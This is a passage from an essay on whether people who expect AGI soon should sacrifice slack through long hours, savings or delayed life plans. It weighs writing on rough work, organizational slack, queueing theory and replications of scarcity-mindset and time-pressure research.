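But the number applies equally to the work that a tired person fails to do next month, so it isn't a reason to sprint. The harm delay does to its victims does justify removing delays that serve no purpose, such as a six-week wait for a signature on a grant application.

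People with the opposite aim can appeal to victims too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against pausing AI on the grounds that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It argues that a pause would scare off investors and stall progress, and people would go on dying of causes that superintelligence might have cured. The post attracted little support on LessWrong. Still, someone who feels strongly that delay kills has to work out whether they mean delay in reducing AI risk or delay in building superintelligence.

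### Stopping at a best guess

The case for rough work is stronger than the case for long hours. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky draws on years of trying to answer questions such as where people should donate. These problems are "wicked" because the goal keeps changing and progress is hard to recognize. Each question raises dozens of others, so a researcher who tries to settle them all never finishes.

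Karnofsky cofounded GiveWell, which recommends charities. When a difficult side question came up there, he would ask colleagues whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on it or write down their current best guess in a few sentences, list it for further investigation and move on. They got to nearly all of these questions over several years. Karnofsky estimates that he ended up about three times as thorough as his cofounder wanted and a third as thorough as he had originally planned.

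He still judges work by how many hours a critic would need to show that a conclusion is badly wrong or much less certain than it appears. He recalls that GiveWell became more successful with donors once a reasonably smart critic with no special knowledge would have needed at least ten hours to do this. He also recommends showing colleagues an outline as early as possible, before the research is done, because they may see that the whole argument needs to change.

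*What's the short timeline plan* (Hobbhahn, 2025) shows how publishing rough work can help in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He published his answer as a "low-effort post" to get suggestions, and within a few days commenters had found two weaknesses. One pointed out that the plan assumed governments would not react in time, and so left out any work aimed at getting them to. Another objected to the claim that catastrophe was very likely if companies skipped any of the most important measures. Hobbhahn accepted this and restated the claim as one about how much risk humanity should take. He might have missed both weaknesses if he had spent months revising the post privately.

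Roughness did little harm in this case because the readers were looking for mistakes and nobody had yet acted on the post. A rough safety test is more dangerous if a company relies on it to release a model, since the test can fail without anyone noticing. The likely direction of the mistakes also matters. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks advocates worry too much about getting AI regulation exactly right. Grace argues that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident, and considers this a tiny harm compared with regulating too little. Anyone who shares wolajacy's fear that a pause would become permanent will want the rules drafted more carefully.

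Karnofsky's advice doesn't depend on a deadline, and he firmly rejects heroic effort. In 2007 he and his cofounder worked through the night trying to publish GiveWell's recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving, but they published the first in early December and the last in about May. He blames the delay on having had no idea how much work was left, which longer hours could not have fixed. He now recommends "jogging" over "sprinting", with at least a little progress on 95% of days, and tells effective altruists to work roughly the same hours and take as much vacation as productive people in other fields. His advice is for people whose high standards stop them from finishing, and he warns that most people who investigate important questions are already too careless.

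### Work that cannot be hurried

Hobbhahn's plan is a form of triage. Its top priorities include keeping the reasoning of AI models readable to people, monitoring what the models do and protecting them from theft. Research into the foundations of alignment ranks lower, because it is too risky a bet if AGI is two or three years away. Hobbhahn compares the plan to asking for a car to at least have brakes before thinking about seatbelts or airbags.

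Even the top priorities include work that takes years. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably cannot put all the strictest recommended security measures in place within two or three years. Some of the measures they will need when AI automates their research may also take years to develop, and will be ready only if somebody starts well before they seem necessary. Hobbhahn also wants everyone at an AI company to put safety first, but expects that culture to be impossible to achieve on a short timeline.

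A near deadline is a reason to start work that takes a long time earlier, and to give up on some of it. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Cotra recommends concentrating on inherently slow work before AI begins to automate its own development. Someone who considers only what can produce results within a year will leave that work undone and be badly placed if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

### Separate decisions

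People who believe a deadline is near often change several things about their lives at once, but each change needs its own justification. The case for working faster is the strongest. Applying for the job now, cutting a step that adds nothing or sending a draft to critics this week gets results sooner without harming anyone's health, and it would still be a good idea if AGI were ten years away.

Longer hours get much less support, even from people who argue for urgency. Jurkovic expects people to need to think clearly while AI transforms the world, and thinks they will need much the same habits to last through that period on a three-year timeline as on a ten-year one. The best defense of overwork is Shlegeris's, which covers only people whom nobody would hire for alignment work if they worked ordinary hours.

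Giving up savings helps only if the money buys something useful, such as a year of unpaid research. Jurkovic expects money to be valuable for seizing opportunities while AI is advancing fastest and is unsure what it will be worth afterwards, which is a reason to keep it accessible. When a commenter mentioned that people with very short timelines might do well to take out bank loans, Jurkovic answered that people in AI safety should probably avoid debt because it could put a security clearance at risk.

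Postponing a family differs from other sacrifices because people cannot always make up for it later. A couple in their late thirties who wait three years to have a child, and then find AGI is still some way off, may have lost the chance. To justify the wait, they need to believe both that their own work in those three years matters a great deal and that they would do it better without a child. Salamon believed roughly that in 2016 and became depressed.

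Whether to stay in school depends on what the course provides. Jurkovic's advice to skip a credential is compatible with Tyre's advice to learn in advance whatever the final stretch will require. A student with an offer of useful safety work has good reason to take a leave of absence, which keeps open the option of returning to the degree. A student who leaves without an offer has more free time but a weaker application.

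## What is slack, and why might strategy need it?

Slack is the "absence of binding constraints on behavior", a definition that LessWrong's reference page *Slack* takes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who introduced this sense of the word in 2017. People who work through their weekends, empty their savings or leave university because of AI risk are using up slack.

### Constraints that bind

A constraint rules something out, but it binds only if it affects what a person does. A six-week deadline doesn't bind a researcher who will finish the report in three. If two colleagues fall ill and the researcher takes over their work, the deadline starts to bind. Slack therefore depends much more on how constraints combine than on how many there are. A person can have plenty of slack under dozens of loose rules, but none under a single tight constraint, such as rent due on Friday, if it determines every other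 decision.

Slack overlaps with freedom, but people mostly talk about freedom when somebody else is restricting them. A junior researcher is free to quit and spend a year on an unfashionable idea, because nobody is stopping them, but with only two weeks' rent in the bank they don't have the slack. Promises people make willingly also reduce their slack, although hardly anyone would call a parent unfree for having to collect a child from school at four.

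Suppose the researcher's employer demands a paper every year. If the employer dropped the demand, the constraint would be gone. A year of savings would act as a buffer, because the researcher could ignore the demand and survive losing the job. An offer from a laboratory that doesn't count papers would add an option.

The essay *On Slack: Having room to be excited* describes slack as roughly spare capacity. More of a resource doesn't always mean more slack. Spare money does little for someone short of time, unless it buys help. Removing a constraint can even reduce slack if other people then expect more. Mobile phones freed people from waiting at home for an important call, and then many employers came to expect an answer at any hour. AI agents that save a researcher ten hours a week will have a similar effect if colleagues immediately fill those hours.

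A sense of duty can constrain people as much as poverty. Altruists who think they owe every spare hour to the victims of a possible catastrophe may have free evenings and savings but no slack, because they feel that both are already committed. This may be why some of the people Salamon talked to couldn't enjoy an idle afternoon even after setting aside a day for it.

### Noticing things

Slack absorbs shocks. A team with a spare week can lose a member to flu and still deliver its work. Slack also lets a team take opportunities, such as a legislator's invitation to comment on a bill by Friday. And as Mowshowitz points out in a passage quoted on the reference page, it lets people turn down bad trades and wait for better ones. These benefits are useful in any job and fairly easy to see afterwards, because it is clear whether the team coped.

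Slack also gives people the space to notice subtle things and think about them, a benefit that is harder to see than the others but matters most for strategy. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raemon describes learning this from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Raemon's team at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong, had taken on many difficult projects at once one December and January, and the two discussed how wise this had been. Raemon listed the usual dangers of having no slack. People might use up all their resources, feel terrible or find it harder to live up to their principles, and several surprise problems might arrive together, so that the team handled them all badly or abandoned some. As Raemon remembers it, Wentworth replied that the point of slack is to give people the space to notice and think about subtle things.

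Raemon divides what people do into deliberate work, rest, and a looser kind of attention in which they mull over things with no immediate bearing on either. When crises pile up, people spend more time on deliberate work. They can cut back on rest for only so long before exhaustion forces them to take a week off. Nothing similar protects the looser attention, so it is the first thing they lose. They miss things they might otherwise have noticed, and have no way of knowing it. For example, a group putting all its time into campaigning for a bill might never stop to wonder whether a different committee now controls it.

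Raemon thinks this loss matters most for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as alignment. That fits Salamon's view that people without an accurate map should keep their general capacities. But the evidence is weak. Raemon doesn't name anything the team failed to notice that winter, though that is hardly surprising, since there is no record of ideas that nobody had. Some people also reflect more when they are overloaded, because thinking about the big picture is a pleasant way to put off a task.

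Raemon's argument partly answers steven0461's question about Egyptology. An hour of Egyptology might help because nothing else needs the person's attention during that time. If so, a long walk or an hour of unhurried thought about AI would help just as much, so the argument supports time without an agenda rather than hobbies in particular.

### The arithmetic of a full schedule

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how waits grow as people fill their last spare hours. In its simplest standard model, one person handles tasks one at a time, in the order they arrive. Tasks arrive at random times, and their lengths vary randomly around an average. Let u be the share of the person's time the tasks take up, which must be below 1 or the backlog grows forever. In the long run, the chance that a new task finds n others ahead of it, including the one in progress, is (1 − u)uⁿ, so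 the average number ahead of it is u/(1 − u). In this model, each of those tasks, even the one in progress, will on average take one more average task length to finish. The new task therefore waits, on average, u/(1 − u) average task lengths before the person starts it.

The average wait is 4 task lengths at 80% use, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. If a typical task takes half a day, someone who goes from 80% to 95% gets about 19% more done, but the average wait for a new task rises from two working days to nine and a half.

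Few people take their tasks strictly in order, however. Suppose that half the tasks are urgent, and that the person always starts an urgent one before any of the others. The overall average stays the same, but the two kinds of task then have very different waits, in task lengths:

| Share of time in use | Average wait | Wait for urgent tasks | Wait for other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
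| 80% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 1.8 | 36.2 |

Even at 95%, the person starts urgent tasks promptly, and nearly all the delay falls on everything else. A review of a group's strategy is usually important but not urgent, so it waits behind press inquiries and grant reports. This resembles Raemon's point about missing signals. A person who judges how things are going by whether urgent work gets done will see little difference between a schedule that is half full and one that is almost full.

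The long waits come from unpredictability. If every task took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If tasks also arrived at regular intervals, a person could fill almost the whole day without any task having to wait. A factory with steady orders needs much less slack than an office that responds to the news.

The model fits strategy work only loosely. Strategists choose many of their own tasks, drop some when the backlog grows, and hurry when they fall behind, all of which shortens the queue. But the model also assumes that every task arrives and eventually gets done, so it leaves out the ideas that may never occur to people who have no time to think. Its exact figures are therefore a poor guide to how full a strategist's week should be. The general pattern is more reliable. When work is unpredictable, filling the last few free hours of a person's week causes far more delay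 than filling the first few.

### Ideas that start out worse

Slack may also protect ideas that people have noticed but can't yet defend. *Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, begins with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which have to evolve in order, and it is useless until all three are present. Each part also increases the food the animal needs by 1%. An animal with only the first part is slightly worse off than its neighbors, and if competition is fierce enough, it always dies. When competition is weaker, some of these animals survive by luck, and after many generations a descendant may have the whole eye and a large advantage. With no competition, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes would not spread. Evolution makes the fastest progress at an intermediate level of competition.

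The planet is only an illustration. Alexander says biologists think each step toward the eye on Earth was useful in itself, and the commenter phi objected that a real eye is too complicated to arise by luck, however weak the competition. But people do face similar choices. Alexander imagines a researcher who could keep publishing fashionable papers that everyone will forget, or start a three-part program that might end in a major discovery. If the university reviews jobs every year, a researcher who chose the program will be halfway through part one when a rival has five papers, and will lose the job even if the program was the better investment.

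No researcher can solve this alone, because anyone who competes less hard falls behind the rest. A university can solve it, for instance by granting tenure, because it gains from the discovery and sets the rules. The same reasoning applies to AI safety groups that have to show results each year to keep their funding. Their staff can't create much slack by deciding to relax, but a funder could by offering longer grants.

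Ideas need similar protection. Slate Star Codex takes an example from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Early sun-centered theories of the planets were much worse than the established earth-centered theory, and astronomers worked on them for decades, mostly out of curiosity, before they could defend them well in a debate. A new strategy for reducing AI risk could start with the same disadvantage. Colleagues with an hour to decide will compare a half-formed proposal with a plan that people have been improving for years, and they will usually be right to prefer the plan on the evidence available that day.

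How much slack a strategy needs also depends on how soon it will be tested. Alexander illustrates this with the strategy game *Civilization*, where players can put everything into an early attack or spend the early game building an economy. On a small map, the attacker reaches the builder before the investments pay off, but on a large one the builder has walls and better weapons by then. A player with no close neighbors can accept being 10% weaker next turn in exchange for being 100% stronger in ten turns, but that trade is probably too risky for a player under threat.

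In AI risk work, timelines are like the distance between players. Jurkovic's advice to drop slow plans suits short timelines, just as an early attack suits a small map. But a player who attacks early knows that axes win battles. People who give up slack for an early push on AI risk are less sure it will work, so exploring alternatives could be worth the time even on a short timeline.

Alexander's real cases are weaker evidence than his thought experiments might suggest. The most famous are Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and Xerox's research center, which developed the graphical user interface. Both belonged to monopolies that could wait ten or twenty years for a return. But they are famous because they succeeded, and a fair test would also count the comfortable monopolies that invented nothing. Alexander also notes that Xerox was not the first company to bring a personal computer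 to market, and suspects that its lack of competition was partly to blame.

### Slack in companies

Management researchers define organizational slack as the resources a unit has beyond the minimum it needs to produce a given output. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) used survey data on 264 functional departments in two multinational corporations and found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal.

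They explain the curve by two opposing effects. Slack lets people try more experiments, but it weakens discipline, so managers let poor projects continue. An invented example shows how these effects can produce a peak in the middle. Suppose a department with a little slack runs 20 experiments, of which 80% are worth running, one with moderate slack runs 50, of which 50% are, and one with a lot of slack runs 80, of which 20% are. The departments end up with 16, 25 and 16 worthwhile experiments.

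This helps explain why both sides of an old dispute over slack could point to evidence. *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) describes opponents who said that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and leads to wasteful research, and supporters who said that people need spare resources to try things that might lead to important innovations. Nohria and Gulati advise managers to ask how much slack is best instead of whether it is good.

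Later research used company accounts instead of surveys. Among listed US companies, the relation between spare cash and research spending looks broadly similar to the earlier result, including in recessions. But *Organizational slack*, which used data on 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found the opposite shape, a U, for slack and company performance. Companies with moderate slack did worst, and the relation varied with the type of slack and the company's strategy. The two curves could both be right, since performance and innovation are different things, but the Taiwanese result makes it risky to assume that a moderate amount of slack is always best.

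None of these studies measured how well anyone judged which goals to pursue. A department can produce many innovations and still be working on the wrong products. The 1996 survey also found only an association. Companies may give more money to departments that already innovate, which would make slack look more useful than it is. And a five-person nonprofit is too different from a department of a multinational for Nohria and Gulati's curve to show how much slack it should have. The research provides some evidence that organizations can have too little slack to explore, and about as much evidence that they can have too much.

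### Drift and focus

What people do with slack depends on what they want, so slack leads a scientist to a discovery only if the scientist wants to make one. In the comments on the Slate Star Codex essay, phi imagines a selfish scientist. With no slack, this scientist publishes fashionable papers to keep the job. With some slack, the scientist publishes just enough to stay employed and plays video games the rest of the time. With guaranteed tenure, the scientist plays video games all day.

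People who chose AI risk work out of conviction are less likely to spend a free month on video games. They can still drift, for instance by endlessly discussing how to prioritize, or by following a line of research that interests them after it has stopped being relevant. Most departures from a reasonable plan are worse than the plan, so exploration helps only if people later compare their findings with what they were doing before and drop most of them. A comment under *Slack in Cells, Slack in Brains* makes the related point that slack helps people in the long run if their spontaneous mental habits are already well calibrated. Someone who worries whenever they are idle may get little from a free afternoon.

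A binding constraint can also improve people's work. Many people concentrate best when the task leaves no room for anything else, as it does for a crew in the middle of a sailing race. Others find that work expands to fill whatever time they give it, and that they are happier with a full calendar than an empty one. Advice to protect their slack could harm such people.

This objection is weaker against people who deliberately use a few constraints and keep the others loose. Karnofsky's habit of stopping at a best guess strictly limited the time spent on each side question, which left GiveWell's researchers time for the rest of the investigation. A team could promise to send a draft to its critics by Friday and keep the following Monday free to think about their replies. Emergency mode puts many parts of life under the same pressure at once, including the time people might use to ask whether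 the pressure is helping.

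## Does a shortage of time or money narrow the mind?

People with full schedules may never review their strategy because other tasks come first. Scarcity theory makes the stronger claim that a shortage changes how people think, so that they overlook things they had time to notice. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir recall that the idea came from trying to explain why poor people often borrow too much. They suspected that the cause was having too little of something, whether money or time, rather than poverty itself. If they are right, critics of emergency mode have experimental support for one step in their argument, that losing slack narrows attention.

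### Focus, neglect and a bandwidth tax

The theory makes three claims. The first is that people who feel short of something concentrate on using it well. The second is that they neglect other things, including information that would help them. Researchers call this combination of focus and neglect tunneling. The third is that preoccupation with a shortage takes up general mental capacity, so people do worse even on unrelated tasks. This loss of capacity is called the bandwidth tax. A scarcity mindset is the state of mind that supposedly produces all three effects.

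If a policy researcher had a report due on Friday, focus would make them edit it with unusual care. Neglect would make them skim past an email from a colleague who had heard that last week the minister already made the decision the report was meant to inform. A bandwidth tax would make them make mistakes on an unrelated expenses form that evening.

The case against emergency mode depends mostly on the claim about neglect, which would explain how capable people could work hard on a plan and miss a better one. Increased focus alone would favor urgency, since people would work more carefully under a deadline. A bandwidth tax would do harm, but it wouldn't explain why strategy should suffer more than other work.

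### Borrowing seconds

Shah and colleagues first tested the theory in 2012, in five experiments with simple games. They gave some players, the "poor", a much smaller budget than others, the "rich". In three experiments, players of *Family Feud* guessed the most popular answers to survey questions, and the poor had 15 seconds a round while the rich had 50. Some players could borrow seconds from later rounds, usually at high interest, while others had to move on when their time ran out. In another experiment, players had a limited number of shots in a game like *Angry Birds*. In the remaining one, they had a limited number of guesses in the word puzzle *Wheel of Fortune*, then took a separate test of attention.

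When another team failed to replicate the *Wheel of Fortune* result, Shah and colleagues repeated all five experiments online. They fixed their methods in advance and analyzed between 876 and 1,439 players in each experiment, many times more than in 2012. Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two showed a much weaker effect in the same direction, and two failed. The table shows seven of the 13, with poor players' results first and rich players' second.

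| Claim | 2012 result | 2019 result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity makes people aim for longer | Poor aimed for longer | Poor aimed for longer | Replicated |
| Scarcity makes people use each shot better (points per shot) | 2.3 and 1.7 | 2.4 and 1.9 | Replicated |
| People short of shots borrow more (share of budget) | 24% and 2% | 20% and 3% | Replicated |
| People short of time borrow more (share of budget) | 22% and 8% | 29% and 8% | Replicated |
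| Poor players who aim for longer then borrow more (correlation) | 0.34 | −0.007 | Failed |
| People short of time ignore useful previews | Previews helped only the rich | No significant difference | Much weaker |
| Scarcity tires people for the next task (correct answers) | 45 and 53 | 44 and 42 | Failed, with the effect reversed |

In 2019, time-poor players who could borrow time at interest scored about 0.9 standard deviations worse than those who could not borrow. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people.) Among time-rich players, the difference was only about 0.1 standard deviations.

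The results on fatigue and neglect were much less favorable to the theory. Poor players did slightly better than rich ones on the attention test, perhaps because the rich had solved many more puzzles and were more tired. The correlation in the fifth row was the best evidence that focus causes neglect. If players borrowed because they were absorbed in the current round, those who aimed most carefully should have borrowed most, but careful aiming and borrowing were unrelated in the larger sample.

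A more direct test of neglect let some *Family Feud* players see the next round's question in advance, which would help them decide when to move on. In 2019 these previews improved rich players' scores by 0.15 standard deviations and poor players' scores not at all, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Shah and colleagues concluded that neglect needs more testing before anyone accepts or rejects it.

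### Running out more often

The results that replicated may not show a change in attention either. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (2026), tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan reanalyzed the 2012 and 2019 data from the *Angry Birds* experiment and ran a further experiment. They argue that the rules of the game explain the results more simply than a scarcity mindset does.

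Each level had seven targets, which disappeared when a player hit them. Poor players had three shots a level and rich players had 15, so the rich took many of their shots when few targets remained, which lowered their average. When tho Pesch and colleagues compared only the first three shots of each level, poor players scored no better than rich ones, and the 2019 sample was large enough to rule out a meaningful difference. Poor players took longer to aim, but this could have been hesitation, and it didn't make their shots better.

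Similarly, poor players borrowed more because they ran out of shots more often. Players could borrow only if they had used up their shots for a level and targets were still standing. In the 2012 data, poor players reached that point on 45% of levels and rich players on 2%. When they could borrow, poor players declined 31% of the time and rich players never did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. There is no sign that poor players were more careless about borrowing.

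The researchers found the same pattern in two of the three time experiments. They could not check the third, which produced the figures of 29% and 8%, because the data did not show when players gave their correct answers. An invented example shows how such a gap could arise there too, even if all the players had the same habits and state of mind. Suppose everyone spends 20 seconds on each question. Rich players, with 50 seconds a round, never borrow. Poor players, with 15 seconds a round, borrow 5 seconds every time. If borrowing is interest-free, their total budget of 300 seconds lasts 15 rounds, and they borrow 75 seconds, a quarter of the budget.

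Borrowing was still a mistake, but rich players also made it when they had the chance. Each tight deadline is another occasion to take time from sleep, exercise or next week's planning, so someone with many deadlines who borrows at an ordinary rate will still end up far more in debt than someone with few. Salamon's warning about borrowing from the future therefore doesn't depend on scarcity theory. If the trouble comes from running out of time so often, the obvious remedy is fewer or looser deadlines.

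### Prices and discounts

With eye-tracking, researchers can measure attention instead of inferring it from scores. Shah and colleagues consider eye-tracking more direct evidence of neglect than their own preview experiment. They cite a 2016 study by Tomm and Zhao, which found that people facing financial scarcity looked more at information about money and did not pay attention to other information.

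Zhao and Tomm also studied how people read a restaurant menu. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that diners with a small budget focused on prices and paid less attention to a discount notice, although the discount would have helped them most. The paper also mentions a field study that found something similar among farmers during droughts.

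The menu result resembles what critics of emergency mode have in mind, because people missed something useful while concentrating on something else. But tho Pesch and colleagues think that only the 2012 games directly tested and supported the full claim, and that the other studies usually cited for tunneling show focus without showing that it makes people miss useful information. Even if those studies do show this, overlooking a notice for a few seconds is very different from overlooking a better strategy for a year, because a strategist can come back to the question the next day and has colleagues who may have seen what they missed.

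### Car repairs and sugarcane

The best-known evidence for the bandwidth tax concerns money. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) begins with experiments on shoppers at a New Jersey mall, about 100 in each. The researchers asked them to imagine a financial problem, such as a car repair, that cost either $150 or $1,500. While the shoppers considered how they would pay, they took two tests. One was Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other measured how well they could resist a first impulse.

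Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well on the tests with the cheap repair in mind, but the poorer shoppers did much worse with the expensive one, while the richer shoppers were unaffected. The difference disappeared when the problems used the same numbers but had nothing to do with money, so large numbers were not the cause. The difference remained when shoppers earned 25 cents for each correct answer. It also remained when they finished dealing with the repair before starting the tests.

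The second study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 99% had loans and 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 13% and 4% afterwards. The same farmers answered an average of 4.35 out of 10 reasoning questions correctly before the harvest and 5.45 after it. After the harvest, they were also faster and made fewer errors on a test of mental control.

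Mani and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The farmers harvested in different months, so the researchers could separate the effect of the harvest from that of the season. Many had already cut their cane but were still waiting for payment, and they showed much the same improvement once the money came, so hard physical work probably did not cause their earlier, lower scores. Farmers first tested after the harvest did about as well on reasoning as those taking the tests for the second time, which suggests that practice did not explain the gain. In a pilot study, food spending and physical signs of stress did not explain the difference either.

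The researchers estimated the effect at about 13 IQ points, comparable to losing a night's sleep, but later studies have mostly found much smaller effects or none. An effect as large as the original estimate would be a serious problem for anyone whose work depends on judgment.

### Twenty attempts to replicate

In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies drawn at random from papers that cited the 2012 games and that they could repeat online. They used 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Many of the studies used priming, which here means prompting people to think about scarcity, for instance by asking them to recall a time when they lacked something.

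Only four replications gave a significant result. The effect was smaller than the original in 80% of the replications and in the opposite direction in 30%. In three of the four successes, researchers made people think about a financial constraint and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. Within this set of studies, scarcity primes had little influence on cognitive ability. Feeling poor may well change what people buy, but that is weak evidence that feeling rushed changes how they think about strategy.

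In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022) withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's, and ran a new attempt separately. They also acknowledged that two of the 20 original findings had been null results. That left 17 originally significant findings, of which four, or about a quarter, replicated. The correction also fixed small errors in two other analyses, which remained non-significant.

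Scarcity researchers, including the three behind the 2012 games, objected to the audit in a published letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). The audit covered only studies that people could take part in online, an important limit that O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore could not test field results like those from Tamil Nadu, where the shortage was real and severe.

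In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, a field experiment based on the design of the mall study, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two poor rural regions of China to imagine needing either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan for an unexpected expense. The larger sum made people in both regions much more worried. In Yunnan, those who imagined the larger sum scored 55% on a reasoning test, compared with 62% for those who imagined the smaller one. In Shaanxi, where the average household earned less than half as much, the larger-sum group scored 60% and the smaller-sum group 58%, not a meaningful difference.

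The theory suggests that the effect should be larger in Shaanxi, the poorer region. One guess is that people there may have been so used to money worries that one more made no difference. But within Yunnan the drop seemed largest among those with the least money, which counts against this explanation. The experiment still shows that people can become much more worried about a shortage without reasoning any worse.

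### Why two averages disagree

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, differ widely on how strongly money is linked to cognitive performance. De Almeida and colleagues pooled 256 results from 29 datasets covering 111,852 people and found that people short of money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests, or 0.15 lower after accounting for education. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 results from 14 studies and found that more money raised scores by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.18. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these estimates equal about 6.5, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

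Szecsi and colleagues also found that their evidence was only 1.35 times as likely if money affects thinking as if it doesn't, a ratio too close to 1 to support either conclusion.

The researchers disagree partly because they studied different questions. De Almeida and colleagues included many studies that compare poor people with richer ones. Poor people often have less schooling, and people who do badly on cognitive tests may earn less as a result, so these comparisons exaggerate how much a shortage affects thinking. The comparisons also capture the effects of a lifetime of poverty. Szecsi and colleagues accepted only studies in which people's actual finances changed before a test, through a cash transfer, a payday or a harvest. These studies give better evidence about cause and effect, but they measure the effects of a brief change, and a single payment may do little to relieve long-term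 poverty.

The kind of comparison cannot be the whole explanation. In de Almeida and colleagues' model, correlational studies that account for education show almost no effect, while experiments show an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. Many laboratory experiments ask people only to imagine or recall a shortage, as in the New Jersey mall, and Szecsi and colleagues left those out. Imagined shortages seem to produce larger effects than real money does, but experiments of this kind replicated badly in the audit. De Almeida and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, while Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence of it that depended on how they did the analysis.

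Results also varied with the source of the money. Szecsi and colleagues found moderate support for an effect in studies of cash transfers and moderate evidence against one around payday, though both conclusions were sensitive to the method of analysis. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues maintain that even small, routine changes in cash can have large psychological effects, and they link several behaviors to a heavier mental load near payday. Results from harvest studies were too scattered for their average to be informative.

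One study that Szecsi and colleagues reviewed is closer to ordinary work than a test of shapes. Some workers in India received nearly a month's wages early, and they made fewer attentional errors on the job than colleagues who were still waiting. This supports the idea that money worries can distract people at work, but it does not show whether the early payment helped because the workers had more money or because they had more than their peers.

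If a shortage does lower test scores, it may do so without using up mental capacity. De Almeida and colleagues found that scores fell about as much on tasks that make little use of working memory, the ability to hold and work with information in mind. If preoccupation were the cause, scores on those tasks should have fallen less. The researchers suggest that stress or lower motivation could explain the drop instead. If they are right, people in emergency mode could have the same trouble without being short of mental capacity.

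### Applying the results to AI researchers

Some people who want to reduce AI risk are short of money. A graduate living on savings while applying for grants has worries like those of the shoppers with an expensive repair, and a larger or more reliable grant might help them think. Most salaried researchers can pay their rent but are short of time.

Among the experiments described here, only the *Family Feud* games made people short of time. The results may apply to educated professionals, because the 143 players in the first of these games came from the Princeton University community, according to an early version of the 2012 paper, *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*. But a player given 15 seconds knows exactly how much time is left and can't change the rules. An AI researcher has only a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and can postpone a report, hand part of it to a colleague or decide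 that it doesn't matter.

A researcher can also believe superintelligence is near without being short of time day to day. Someone who expects it in 2028 may still have every weekend free, while someone who expects it in 2060 may be working until midnight to meet a grant deadline. The games imposed an actual shortage, so they are more relevant to the researcher with the deadline. For the one who expects superintelligence in 2028, the closest comparison is with studies that made people think about a shortage, which are the least reliable part of the research. Subjective scarcity, the feeling of not having enough, is central to the theory, but only four of the 11 papers in Szecsi and colleagues' review examined it.

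The size of the effect also matters to the critics' case, because the value of each hour must fall by a fifth to cancel a 25% gain in hours. The farmers' reasoning scores happened to be a fifth lower before the harvest. Szecsi and colleagues' average implies a loss of less than one IQ point, which would probably reduce the value of an hour by much less than a fifth. But nobody knows how a test score translates into the quality of a strategy, and one overlooked fact can sometimes ruin a plan made by very intelligent people.

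A better test for this purpose would give teams of researchers the same problem but different deadlines, and put a useful fact outside their assigned reading. Every team would need the same amount of free time in which to come across the fact, so that rushed teams didn't miss it just because they had less opportunity. If they still missed it more often, that would be good evidence that the shorter deadline had narrowed their attention.

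The distinction also affects the remedy. If rushed researchers overlook things only because their days are full, a free afternoon each week should let them notice more. If urgency has changed how they think, they may spend that afternoon thinking about the same urgent problem. Several people told Salamon something similar about the days they had set aside for hobbies and friends. Their reports fit a scarcity mindset better than most of the experiments do, but they would fit depression or ordinary fear equally well.

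## Does time pressure make complex judgments worse?

A deadline can make a decision worse without changing anyone's state of mind, because a careful comparison may take longer than the time available. How much worse the decision gets depends on what people leave out.

### Fifteen seconds to choose a gamble

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) had 16 students at Duke University choose repeatedly among four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes and paid up to $9.99. The outcomes had the same probabilities in all four gambles, but the payoffs differed. Boxes on a screen hid the numbers, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the researchers could record what the students looked at, in what order and for how long. Students had unlimited time for half of their 40 choices and 15 seconds each for the other half.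 In pilot studies, unhurried students had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

With 15 seconds, the students spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67. They opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome. They also seemed to compare all the gambles on one outcome more often, instead of working through one gamble at a time, though this shift fell just short of statistical significance.

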